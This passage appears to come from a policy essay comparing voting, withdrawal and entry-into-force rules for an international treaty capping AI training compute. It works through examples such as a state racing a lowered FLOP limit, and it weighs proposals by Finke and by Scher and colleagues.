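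Suppose the same 40 parties ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. On 1 March, researchers publish a method that halves the computation needed for any given capability. On 1 April, the technical body proposes halving the limit to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Nine parties oppose this, including two of the six main AI states. A company in one of these two, state E, plans a training run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Rule | Result | Date the lower limit applies | What E needs to stop it |
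|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus at a yearly meeting on 1 October | Blocked | Never | Its own objection |
| Two majorities at the same meeting, with effect six months later | Adopted by 31 votes to 9, with four of the six AI states in favour | 1 April of the next year | One more AI state or five more parties |
| Automatic after 60 days unless a third of the parties object | Adopted, because only nine of the 14 necessary parties object | 31 May | Five more parties |

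With the new method, the company's planned run would produce a model that would previously have taken 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well above the original limit. Under consensus, the company can train this model legally at any time. Under the two-majority rule, it has 13 months from the discovery to do so, and under the automatic rule it has three. If the company publishes the weights before the lower limit applies, the parties can't undo the release.

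Even the automatic rule lets the permitted level of capability rise. If ordinary progress continues at a factor of three a year, by the following April the halved limit will allow a model that would have taken about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the discovery. The parties would need to cut the limit by another 70% to return to the original level of capability.

State E could also leave the agreement. If the agreement required four months' notice, E could give notice after losing the October vote and leave on 1 February, two months before the lower limit took effect. If it required 12 months' notice, the limit would bind E for six months.

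### Leaving the agreement

Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to withdraw and stay ahead. Finke also argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that restricts their sovereignty too much. Finke would not include a right to withdraw if no outside country could develop advanced AI.

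Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice of withdrawal and much harsher terms. A departing state would have to give up its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to develop superintelligence, other states could act against it, including with military force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one withdrawal could lead other states to leave and join a race.

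The two proposals have opposite weaknesses. Finke's terms would let E escape an unwelcome vote before it had any effect. The terms proposed by Scher and colleagues would make the consequences of losing a vote so severe that a major power might refuse to join any agreement in which others could outvote it.

The proposals also differ on how long the limits should last. Finke's agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the signatories couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state that wanted no limits would gain bargaining power as the end approached, because the others would need its consent to continue. If unanimous agreement on the conditions seems too unlikely, Finke suggests that the signatories could name a smaller group whose approval would be enough.

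The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They argue that it would withstand short-term pressure to relax the limits because the council can change it only by consensus. But a fixed compute limit becomes less restrictive as training methods become more efficient, even without a vote. The draft would also ban research into such methods, which could slow this change if states managed to enforce it.

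### When the agreement takes effect

A government may fear that it will restrict its own companies while foreign rivals carry on. To reassure it, negotiators could make the agreement binding only once certain named states have ratified it, or once its members hold a set share of the world's AI computing power.

If a treaty can take effect only after every state on a list ratifies it, any of those states can block it by doing nothing. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and Baker noted in 2023 that it was not on track to take effect.

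A required share of computing power can create the same problem. If members must together hold a share *q*, any state with more than 1 − *q* can stop the agreement from taking effect. With a requirement of 80%, a state with 21% has a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar rule, based on industrialised countries' emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which gave Russia leverage.

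Computing power is also harder to assign to a country than emissions. If an American company owned a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, negotiators would have to decide which country's share it counted towards. Their choice could determine which states had a veto.

Naming only the United States and China may be simpler, since the agreement depends on them anyway. Chip registers and inspections could start once a few states had ratified, with the ban on large training runs taking effect only after both countries joined. Early members would gain experience with inspections before they had to give up any training runs.

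### Strict without the main AI states or weak with them

Majority voting could produce a strict agreement that leaves out the countries whose models it is meant to limit. Other countries would have few ways to pressure them. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would restrict trade in AI products with countries that don't enforce international standards. The review also cites research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. But if both leading AI states stayed out, the trade restrictions would mainly cut members off from the best models.

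A weak agreement that everyone joins could also do harm. Suppose it requires governments to stop a release only if the chance of severe misuse is above 10%. A company could publish a model with a 9% risk and claim the model met an international standard. Governments with stricter rules might face pressure to relax them for their own companies. Under a consensus rule, the company's government could block any later correction. A strict agreement among fewer countries might not prevent the release, but it wouldn't make the release look acceptable.

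The case for starting with a weak agreement depends largely on whether it can become stricter. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. For example, governments greatly strengthened the rules after Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. This supports starting with a permissive compute threshold if the agreement also creates inspectors and lets the parties tighten the limit without every state's consent. The argument is much weaker if every change requires consensus.

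If negotiators can't persuade the United States or China to accept a strict threshold, they may do better to accept a looser one at first and insist on a workable rule for changing it. But both governments would probably recognise the value of that rule, and might resist it more strongly than a strict initial threshold.
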